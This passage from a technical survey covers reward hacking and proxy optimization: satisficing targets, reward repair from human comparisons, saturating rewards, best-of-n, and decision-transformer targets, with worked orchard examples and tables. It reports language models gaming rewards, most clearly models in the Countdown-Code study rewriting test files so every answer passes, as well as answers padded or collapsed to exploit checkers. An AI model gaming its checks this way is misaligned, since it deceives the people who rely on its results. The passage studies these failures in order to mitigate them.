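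Their second theorem gives the condition for unlimited damage. Consider the set of states that are within the resource limit and have utility at or above a given level, ignoring the minimums. Suppose this set is compact at every level, which here means that no attribute in it can grow or shrink forever. Then maximizing any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, as long as an uncounted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds.

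Neth argues that this condition is too weak because it shows only what would happen if the minimums were low enough. In the example they are 0, which limits the loss. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, though maximizing a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacements:

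- **Minimal Balance.** In every best attainable state, at least one uncounted attribute is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches a best state.
- **Actual Balance.** Some uncounted attribute is above its minimum today, and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

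The example meets Minimal Balance, because the best state has all four attributes at 5. With the higher starting point, it also meets Actual Balance, because if one attribute is 0, the other three can add up to at most 17.3, which is less than 18. With the lower starting point, it doesn't meet Actual Balance, and maximizing the proxy helped.

These conditions look common, since most designers leave out something that matters, and most things that matter could still get worse. Neth calls the problem "quite robust", so this critique of the model does little to show that targets are unnecessary. However, the theorems describe only where maximization ends up, and a weak optimizer might never get there. They also assume that the agent has enough control to trade one attribute for another. Neth grants that a lack of control could prevent the harm but considers it unwise to rely on this.

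Heitzig uses the same model to argue for targets, reasoning that an agent that aims for a moderate proxy score will take less from the attributes it ignores. In the table, a system that stops at a proxy score of 10 reaches the best state. But the target doesn't guarantee this, because a system could also score 10 with both ignored attributes at 0, for a utility of only 10.

In the model, the best state has a utility of 20, and maximizing the proxy yields 14.1. If the designers would otherwise maximize the proxy, they should be willing to give up as much as 5.9 units of utility to find the true objective and maximize that instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favor changing the proxy repeatedly. At each stage, the new proxy covers the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most and the least utility, and the system holds all the others fixed. They show that, under their compactness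 condition, this process converges to the best state. As Neth objects, someone would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies mainly because they can't do that.

Neth's more modest suggestion is to maximize the best available proxy until things start to get worse, then stop, improve the proxy and start again. Designers need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be difficult because harm may be delayed or have another cause. The system also has to let people switch it off.

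### Correcting the score with comparisons

People who can't write down the right reward can often tell which of two episodes they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to correct an existing reward instead of learning a new one from nothing. Their method, preference-based reward repair, repeats four steps:

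1. Train an agent to maximize the current reward.
2. Pair its episodes with episodes from a reference policy, such as a rule of thumb or an older system.
3. Ask a person which episode in each pair is better.
4. Train a network $g$ on all the answers so far, add it to the original reward $\hat r$, and start again with $\hat r+g$.

The reference policy only has to behave differently enough from the agent for a person to notice what is wrong with the agent, so it doesn't have to be good. If the two policies are too similar, a variant of the method can compare two other policies that differ more and might still be optimal.

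Suppose the agent in the orchard shakes twice and collects 24 apples, while the reference policy picks by hand and collects 8. The owner prefers the second day. The correction could raise the reward for picking or lower the reward for shaking, and the comparison fits both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose the second, because in most known cases of reward hacking the proxy gives too much reward to something bad. Their loss is

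$$\mathcal L(g)=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r+g)+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big],$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over episode $\tau$. The first term makes the repaired reward agree with the answers. The second keeps the correction near zero for pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly, and the third does the same for the better episode in pairs it ranked wrongly. What remains is to lower the score of the worse episode. A correction of −20 for the day of shaking leaves it with 4 points against 8 for picking. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so that later answers can override the assumption if it is false.

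On a set of tasks that other researchers designed to provoke reward hacking, the method matched or beat all the alternatives, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. It also needed substantially fewer comparisons to train good policies. This is good evidence that a bad reward can be a useful starting point. In one motivating example, a traffic controller's reward is based on high average speed, which cars can achieve by blocking the on-ramps. Almost everything about that reward is sensible, so a few corrections may be enough.

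Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a bound on the total performance a variant loses while learning, which matches the bound for an earlier method up to constants. The proof covers small tasks in which the true return is a weighted sum of known features.

The comparisons in the experiments came from a simulated judge, which made random errors but based its answers on the true reward. Real people can miss an exploit consistently, and then more comparisons won't reveal it. The method also finds a flaw by letting an agent exploit it first. That is fine in a simulator, but the orchard's owner would learn that the agent breaks branches after it had already broken some.

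### Refusing to learn from a suspicious reward

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that uses what it has learned so far to decide which new experiences to learn from, without asking people for comparisons.

Many agents store each step they take, with the reward it brought, and train on the stored steps again and again. This agent also learns a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the next reward, and a value function $Q_\theta$, which predicts all future reward. When a reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the agent runs a test before storing the step:

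1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step and one without.
2. It runs both copies for $n$ steps and scores them with its current, frozen predictions,
$$\hat G_n=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k R_\psi(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n),$$
where $\gamma<1$ discounts later rewards.
3. It stores the step if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the step and restarts the episode.

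In one test, the agent earns reward by moving a box upward. A cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points, which the agent can collect repeatedly by continuing to push the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from this bonus starts pushing the box down. The frozen predictions score this behavior as worse, so the agent rejects the step. The agent accepts the bonus in a variant where collecting it doesn't interfere with moving the box, so it isn't simply avoiding every surprise.

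Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. Standard agents learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The new agent never saw the true reward, but its final performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on it. An agent that stopped learning before it encountered the flaws did much worse on the robot tasks, so the new agent did not avoid the flaws simply by ceasing to learn.

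They also prove a guarantee. Suppose the score $\hat J$ of each copy is within $\epsilon$ of its true expected return $J^*$. If the agent accepts a step, then

$$J^*(\pi_{\text{with}})\ge \hat J(\pi_{\text{with}})-\epsilon\ge \hat J(\pi_{\text{without}})-\epsilon\ge J^*(\pi_{\text{without}})-2\epsilon .$$

One acceptance can therefore cause a loss of at most $2\epsilon$. But an agent accepts many steps, and the bound doesn't prevent small losses from adding up. Accurate scoring was also easier in the experiments than it would be in practice, because the copies ran in the true environment or in a correct model of it.

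The method needs an initial set of experiences in which nothing exploits the reward. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these experiences in versions with the flaw removed, so they had to know what the flaw was. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely trigger the flaws. One robot arm, for instance, has to stay within a small region for 15 consecutive frames to earn a false bonus of 50. The orchard's flaw is much easier to trigger. A robot that acts at random will soon shake a tree and collect 12 apples, so it will learn from the start that shaking is what the owner wants.

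## Does a target reduce exploitation of a flawed reward?

Repairing a reward requires finding its flaw. A target leaves the flaw in place and relies on the agent rarely exploiting it. This can work if exploits are rare among answers with moderate scores and common among answers with very high scores.

### A count of answers

Suppose a developer samples 1,122 answers to one prompt from a language model that has not yet trained against the reward model, and scores them all. Most of the answers are honest, and their true value equals their score. Twenty of them exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worth nothing. (These are invented numbers.)

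| Score | Honest answers | Exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 5 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 100 | 5 | 5.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column shows the expected value for an agent that picks at random among the answers with a given score. This value is highest at 6, so 6 is the best target. Exploits are no more common at 8 than at 4, and they outnumber honest answers at 8 only because so few honest answers score that high.

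A maximizer takes an answer that scores 10 and has a true value of 0. A satisficer that accepts any score of 6 or more gets an average true value of only 5.26, because it sometimes accepts an exploit that scores 8 or 10. Developers often use *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Here its average true value is 4.11 with one draw, 4.72 with 15, 2.63 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

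Best-of-n does best at around 15 draws, but still falls well short of 5.71. No rule that selects by score alone can beat the best target, because any such rule yields a weighted average of the values in the last column, which can't exceed the largest of them. But the developer sees only the scores, so they have to guess which target is best. If they guess 8, they get 2.29, which is worse than taking an answer at random.

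The calculation also assumes that the agent samples from a distribution we trust, here the original model. A trained agent may not do this. All 105 answers that score 6 meet the target equally well, so training could settle on one of the five exploits and return it every time. A KL penalty helps with this. If training minimizes the squared distance from a target $t$ plus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy is

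$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-(r(x,y)-t)^2/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for all answers with the same score, so honest answers that score 6 still outnumber exploits with that score by 20 to 1, as in the original model. Real training only approximates this policy, so the ratio may change.

### When is a very high score bad news?

In the count, an answer is either honest or worthless. A more general model treats the score $U$ as the true value $V$ plus an error $X$, for answers drawn from the trusted distribution. Let $V$ and $X$ be independent and average 0. If both follow a normal distribution, then

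$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=t]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,t,$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any score is real. An answer that scores 6 is worth 3 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth 5. High scores are disappointing, but a higher score is always better, so stopping at a target only loses value.

The result changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A very high score then most likely comes from a huge error, so it is weak evidence about the true value. The table compares the two cases when $V$ is normal with variance 1. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often.

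| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the best target is a little above 3.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) study an agent that accepts any answer scoring at least $t$, which they note could model a satisficer. They prove results for the case where the reward model's error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value falls back to the original model's average as $t$ grows. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. Whether a satisficer with a high target improves on the original model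 therefore depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

To find out how often real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores from two open models. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. A developer might conclude from this that it is safe to maximize the reward.

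But the theorem about thin tails also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. It is far from true in the count above, where every answer with an error is worthless. This is why the maximizer ends up with 0, well below the original model's average of 4.11. With independent errors, optimization could at worst bring no gain over that average in the limit. So if training makes answers worse than they were at the start, some of what raises the score must also lower the quality.

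### Measured rises and falls

For best-of-n, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the expected true reward has at most one turning point. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let $r_t(u)$ be the average true reward at that percentile. The highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the expected true reward is

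$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du .$$

As $n$ grows, $f$ can only keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, the peak is called the *hacking threshold*. We can find it by setting the derivative of $f$ to zero, but this requires estimating $r_t$ from a sample of answers with true scores.

They looked for this pattern in 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. An established reward model supplied the true reward, and much smaller models trained on its preferences served as the proxies. In the runs they show, a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately wrong. In some of these runs, the true reward rose and then fell as $n$ grew. This matches the invented count, although the "true" reward here is the score from a better reward model.

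Even a small flaw in the reward can matter. In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues used a proxy that agreed with the true reward except on the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers, which it ranked in reverse. With about 50 or more draws, a softer selection rule tuned to this flaw achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n.

Other experiments show that the fall often doesn't happen. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) generated many small tasks, such as grids and random networks of states, each with a true reward and a series of proxies increasingly unlike it. They optimized each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3 percent of about 30,000 experiments, the true return ended below its peak.

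So in about four cases out of five, fully maximizing the proxy did not lower the true return, and a lower target would probably have given up some of it. The exact figure is weak evidence about other settings because these proxies were random mixtures. A person may design a better proxy than a random one, and a language model has far more ways to exploit a proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues also explain the fall geometrically. We can represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each return increases steadily in its own fixed direction. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true return rises too at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along it, and this new direction may lower the true return. The same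 can happen at each further face.

They use this to design a rule for stopping training before the turn. Stopping training differs slightly from setting a target, because stopping keeps the policy reached so far, while a target accepts any policy whose proxy return matches it, including ones on a worse face of the solid.

The fall also occurs in current training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models for clinical counseling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, its score rose continuously while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Patterns that the reward model favored spread to most answers and even to the language model's written reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. Their remedy is a form of reward repair in which another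 language model regularly reads the answers and writes new penalties for bad patterns.

### Training toward the score of a human answer

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested a target-matching loss on language models. Their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration, requires a human-written answer $y_d$ for each prompt. The reward model scores the human answer and the language model's answer $y$, and the language model receives

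$$R(x,y)=-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_d)\big)^2 .$$

The highest possible reward is 0, which the language model gets when its answer scores the same as the human one. The formula uses only the human text's score, so the model doesn't have to imitate the text itself. (The next section covers prompts that have no human answer.) Rita and colleagues trained with PPO on three tasks and used a 70-billion-parameter chat model to judge the results.

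In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model continued Wikipedia articles. The reward was the average log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model gave to each word or piece of a word, so predictable text scored higher. Human text averaged −1.95. A model trained to maximize this reward reached −0.19 by repeating the same sentences, and the judge classified only 1 percent of its texts as human-written. The model trained toward the human scores averaged −1.94, and the judge classified 33 percent of its texts as human-written. The judge did the same for 20 percent of the original model's texts and 73 percent of real articles.

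The target clearly prevented exploitation here. However, the developers could have gotten about the same benefit without extra training by adjusting how the original model samples its words.

The second task was to complete movie reviews so that they were positive, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The last two columns give the shares of reviews that the judge considered positive and human-written, respectively.

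| Training | Average reward | Positive | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews, for comparison | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| None | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Imitate the human reviews | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Maximize, no KL penalty | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Maximize, KL weight 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Maximize, KL weight 0.3 | 2.01 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Match the human score | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

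Maximizing reward without a KL penalty ruined the writing, and aiming for the target avoided this. But maximizing with a KL weight of 0.1 did slightly better than the target on both measures, even though its average reward was well above the human level. The target's advantage is that Rita and colleagues didn't have to search for it, whereas they found good KL weights only by training with several.

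The third task was to summarize Reddit posts. Its reward model learned from human preferences, so this task is the closest of the three to how developers train chat models.

| Training | Average reward | Tokens | Good summary | Accurate | Natural | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries, for comparison | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.45 | 115 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
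| Maximize, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Maximize, tuned KL weight | 3.92 | 136 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Match the human score | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Match the human score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

Plain maximization did little harm in this task. It pushed the reward far above the human level, but the judge still rated its summaries at least as highly as those of the model with a target. Rita and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have been good. The judge may also have been too lenient to distinguish the two models, since it approved of almost everything, and they say its ratings are mainly useful for detecting extreme failures. Either way, the result doesn't support using a target in this task, which is the most realistic of the three.

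### Features without a target

The summaries also show that a target on the score leaves other features, such as length, free to change. Human summaries were about 40 tokens long. The original model's were 115, and those from the model trained toward the human scores were 138, longer than the maximizer's. A long summary can score the same as a good short one, so the loss did not train the model to be brief.

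Rita and colleagues then added a second squared distance, between the lengths of the model's summary and the human one. The average length fell to 39.4 tokens, and the share of verbose summaries fell from 0.87 to 0.40. A maximizer with a length penalty came close, at 50 tokens and 0.44, but again only after a search for the right weight.

This fix works for features that somebody thinks to measure, but other features can change too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence in them, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their original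 levels, so the penalty seems to have caused the shift.

Their explanation is that features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together and all raise the score. If training can no longer raise the score through one of them, it does so through the others. A target for length could have the same effect as a penalty if the agent still maximizes everything else. A target for the total score should reduce the problem, because the agent has nothing more to gain once it reaches the target. It can't eliminate the problem, because the agent may still use any of these features to reach the target.

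Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can tell whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the test includes the true reward of each answer. This is because the shift appears only in the trained model's answers, which differ from those in the test. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They advise training or selecting with the corrected reward, then measuring several features of the resulting answers. The same advice applies to targets, and Rita's group did measure length this way.

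### Squared distance also penalizes variance

SatisfIA's planner and the constrained training of Moskovitz and colleagues put the target on the average score. Reward Calibration from Demonstration puts it on each answer, which is a stricter demand. For any random score $R$ and target $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-t)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[R]-t\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(R).$$

Writing $R-t$ as $(R-\mathbb{E}[R])+(\mathbb{E}[R]-t)$ and expanding the square gives a cross term that averages to zero. The expected loss is therefore the variance of $R$ plus the squared difference between its mean and the target.

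In the two-round orchard with a target of 6 apples, this gives:

| Policy | Average | Variance | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand once, then idle | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| By hand once, then a coin toss on repeating it | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Shake once, then idle | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Shake twice | 12 | 72 | 108 |

If the target applies to the average, the coin toss and the single shake get the same score. Minimizing squared distance from the target strongly favors picking by hand and also rules out SatisfIA's climate lottery.

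The difference matters for exploitation too. Suppose a model's answers normally score 4 and the target is 6. The model could reach an average of 6 by leaving 999 answers out of 1,000 unchanged and finding an exploit that scores 2,004 in the other. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average by any amount this way while its KL divergence from the original model stays arbitrarily close to zero, so a KL penalty can't be relied on to prevent it. A target on each answer prevents it easily, because the expected squared distance from the target is almost 4,000 for the exploiting policy in the example, compared with 4 for a model that always scores 4.

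Shaking loses in the orchard only because its yield is unpredictable. The penalty on variance does not account for the damage to the trees, so if the robot found an equally harmful method that always yielded 6 apples, squared distance would favor that method over picking by hand.

The loss can also make an agent aim below its target $t$. Suppose the standard deviation of the return is always half its average $m$, so policies with higher average returns are also less predictable. The loss is then $(m-t)^2+m^2/4$, which is smallest at $m=0.8\,t$. The agent therefore aims for an average return of 80 percent of the target, even though it could average the full target.

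### Ceilings and saturating rewards

A developer can also keep an ordinary maximizer and change the reward so that raising an already high score adds little or nothing. The simplest change is to cap the reward $r$ at a ceiling $c$, giving $\min(r,c)$, which makes the agent indifferent between all answers that score at least $c$. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed ceilings on a 2-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. Lower ceilings led to lower proxy scores and better answers, as judged by a larger model. A larger KL penalty had a similar effect.

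Their preferred method lets the reward level off gradually. For each prompt, the original model also writes a reference answer, which scores $r_{\text{ref}}$, and the new model receives

$$r_{\text{RL}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}} .$$

The agent's reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. Scoring two points higher adds 0.38, the next two points add 0.10, and the two after that add less than 0.02. A higher score always earns more, but the gain soon becomes very small.

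Fu and colleagues compared this with other ways of changing the reward or the reward model. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model to the original, adjusted for length.

| Reward in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Plain score from an average of five reward models | 60.7% |
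| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Saturating reward | 70.8% |

The model trained on the plain score was no longer useful. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, a model from a similar run praised Caribbean beaches at length without comparing prices.

The clipped reward also has a ceiling, but it failed completely, probably because the ceiling depends on the running average and so rises whenever the model's scores rise. Simon's aspiration level also rises after success. This makes sense for a house seller who knows what money is worth, but when the score is flawed, a rising level leads the agent toward the exploits.

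The rescaled reward's success is harder to explain, because it did nearly as well as the saturating reward despite having no fixed stopping point. Its win rate did decline in a second round of training, while the saturating reward's held up. Part of the benefit of both may be unrelated to flaws in the score. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make this difficult. Fu and colleagues believe a steadier critic is an important reason their method works.

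GRPO has no critic, so it gives a better test of whether a saturating reward reduces exploitation itself. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate under the plain score fell from about 68 to 52 percent while the score kept rising. Under the saturating reward, the win rate fell only to about 62 percent. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate didn't decline for long under either reward, and it ended slightly higher under the plain score, at 84 percent against 81. The saturating reward seems to help where exploitation occurs, but the effect is much smaller than in the table.

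The method also did little to improve the best model from each run. It mainly helped by keeping the model good for longer, so the developer could stop training at almost any point in a wide window.

The reward model's predicted preference tracked the judge's opinion up to about 0.8 and then became unreliable, which bears on where to set a target. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference answer. The saturating reward still increases slightly above that score. A ceiling set there would give no further reward, and a target-matching loss with its target there would push the model back down.

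### When an exploit earns exactly the target

These methods can exclude only exploits that earn more than the target. An exploit that earns the same reward as an honest answer meets any target that the honest answer meets, and this happens whenever the reward is pass or fail.

Suppose a passing answer gets a reward of 1 and a failing one gets 0, and we train the agent to minimize the squared distance between its reward and a target $t$. The loss is then $(1-t)^2$ for passing and $t^2$ for failing. Passing has the lower loss whenever $t$ is above one half, so a target of 0.9 trains the same behavior as a target of 1, which is maximization. If $t$ is below one half, the agent does best by failing on purpose. A target on the average pass rate avoids both outcomes, but an agent could meet a target of 60 percent by cheating on 60 percent of its attempts.

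*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that makes it easy to tell cheating from honest success. The model has to combine given numbers to make another number, for example 2, 5 and 10 to make 20. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can solve the problem honestly by filling in $2\times5+10$, or cheat by rewriting the test so that every answer passes or by changing the problem to an easier one. All three earn a reward of 1.

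They trained eight language models on this reward with GRPO, and only two learned to cheat. They then added a common preliminary stage in which the models imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. The stronger model had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and because those cheats passed the test, they made up 1.2 percent of the training examples. After this stage, several models that hadn't cheated before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One cheated in more than 96 percent of its final attempts, while another of similar size hardly cheated at all.

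Lowering the target would not have helped any of these models, because cheats and honest solutions earn the same reward. Information that distinguishes the two did help. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples before the imitation stage, the model stayed honest and solved about 78 percent of the problems, the best result of any condition. They also tried lowering the reward for a pass if the model had tampered with the files, which a simple file comparison can detect. This reduced cheating to below 20 percent while honest performance kept improving. Instructions not to tamper also reduced cheating, but honest performance fell to zero under the stricter wording.

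The same thing happens when a program checks only part of what the user wants. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on IFTrain, a public dataset that rewards following checkable instructions, such as using a certain word three times. By step 180, the model was earning the full reward of 1.0, but its median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and the answers included empty section headings and a single phrase repeated many times. These answers followed the checked instructions but ignored the task.

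No target could have prevented this, because the full reward is already the maximum and an honest answer gets no more. The reward also did not account for length, as with the Reddit summaries, but this time the answers became too short instead of too long.

Goldstein and colleagues avoided the collapse by changing what the reward measures. In their own dataset, the task is to write a document on a given topic, and most of the reward depends on requirements for each section, including what it has to discuss. A language model judges the content. The same base model did not collapse when trained on this dataset, even in a version whose prompts resemble those of IFTrain. On two outside benchmarks its scores rose by 0.9 and 0.3 points, while training on IFTrain lowered them by 1.8 and 0.8. These differences are small, and the judge can make mistakes, so a section can earn credit for a requirement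 it doesn't meet.

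## How the target is estimated for each task

A target helps only if it is roughly right. In the invented count of answers, a target of 6 gave the best result, and a target of 8 did worse than picking an answer at random. SatisfIA's planner can compute each task's feasibility interval from its world model. An agent without such a model has to get its target from someone else's work, from recorded episodes or from its own experience.

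Most published methods estimate how much reward a task allows, because their designers want as much reward as possible. A developer who distrusts the reward still has to choose a target below that estimate. The proxy points of Moskovitz and colleagues are estimates of how much reward the agent should aim for, but finding them requires a measure of true quality.

### The score of a human answer

A simple way to estimate the target is to score a good answer to the same prompt, as in Reward Calibration from Demonstration. A reward model's scores shift arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, but this shift cancels when the agent's answer is compared with the good one, because it affects both equally.

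Separate targets also preserve the natural differences in score between prompts. Rita and colleagues compared the spread of scores for each model's Reddit summaries with that for human summaries, using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The divergence was 0.04 for the model with targets, 0.09 for the maximizer with a tuned KL weight and 0.45 for the plain maximizer.

The choice of demonstrations determines how high the targets are. Developers can filter existing texts for quality, ask annotators to mark the best answers, or take answers from a stronger model. A target based on a single answer may be too high or too low, either because the answer is unusually good or bad for its prompt or because the reward model scores it wrongly. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that the method reproduces biases in the demonstrations, although only those that affect the score.

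A human answer shows that a person can reach its score honestly, but not that the model can. If the answer depends on facts the model doesn't know, the model may be able to match that score only by making facts up.

The method can use only prompts that have a demonstration. Rita and colleagues suggest training a second network, a regressor, to predict the demonstration's score from the prompt, but leave this to future work. Its typical error would be to average the scores of prompts it can't tell apart. For example, suppose it can't distinguish hard prompts, where human answers score 2, from equally common easy ones, where they score 6. If trained on squared error, it would predict 4 for both. That target is too low for the easy prompts and too high for the hard ones, where the incentive to cheat is strongest.

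### High but plausible returns

For tasks with many steps, a network can learn to estimate the target from recorded episodes. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single network on episodes from 41 Atari games, ranging from beginner to expert play. The network looks at the screen, predicts how the rest of the episode might turn out, and then chooses an action to match that prediction, so no one has to set a target for each game.

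The network's prediction is a probability $P_\theta(R)$ for each possible return $R$. Sampling from it directly would often produce a mediocre target, because much of the recorded play was mediocre. Lee and colleagues therefore favor high returns:

$$P(R\mid\text{expert})\;\propto\;P_\theta(R)\,\exp\!\Big(\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\Big).$$

$\kappa$ is set to 10 and returns range from −20 to 100, so each additional 12 points multiplies a return's weight by about 2.7. Suppose the network expects a return of 10 with probability 70 percent, 40 with probability 29 percent and 70 with probability 1 percent. Reweighting changes these probabilities to about 12, 62 and 26 percent. The agent samples a new target from the reweighted probabilities at every step, so it doesn't need to subtract the rewards it receives from an initial target.

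Across the games, the agent scored 126 percent of human level on a combined measure, compared with 101 percent for the recorded play. But the exponential factor also magnifies errors in the probabilities of high returns. If the network in the example wrongly assigned a one-in-a-thousand chance to a return of 100, the agent would choose that impossible target about a quarter of the time.

Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, argue that one formula can't suit every game. Its upper limit, $R_{\text{high}}$, is the highest return in any game, and some games never come near it. Tatematsu and Wachi replace the exponential with the share of episodes at each return that are labeled expert, calculated from each game's own record. For the game Amidar, this share follows a bell curve more closely than an exponential. They also correct the network's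 predictions toward the recorded returns when the two disagree. These changes improved play across a range of games without further training, but someone must decide which episodes count as expert.

### Why an expectile approximates a maximum

Another approach trains the network to predict the highest return directly. *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains the need for this with a small maze in which two recorded paths cross. One begins at the starting point but never reaches the goal, for a return of 0, and the other begins elsewhere and reaches the goal, for a return of 1.

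An agent that starts with a request for 0 walks to the crossing and then follows the failed path. The training data has no example of a request for 1 at the starting point, so an agent given that request may do something arbitrary there, such as walk into a bomb and lose a point. The right request is 0 at the start and 1 at the crossing. An agent that uses it follows the first half of one path and the second half of the other, which researchers call *stitching*.

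Reinformer learns such requests with a lopsided version of squared error. For a recorded return $g$ and a prediction $\hat g$, the loss is

$$L_m(g,\hat g)=\big|\,m-\mathbb 1(g<\hat g)\,\big|\,(g-\hat g)^2 ,$$

where $\mathbb 1(g<\hat g)$ is 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. A prediction that is too low has weight $m$, and one that is too high has weight $1-m$. With $m=0.5$ the two errors count equally, and the best prediction is the average. With $m=0.9$, predicting too low costs nine times as much as predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction moves up.

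Take the three orchard days with returns of 8, 16 and 28. For $m$ above one half, the best prediction $e$ lies between 16 and 28 and balances the weighted errors:

$$m\,(28-e)=(1-m)\,\big[(e-16)+(e-8)\big].$$

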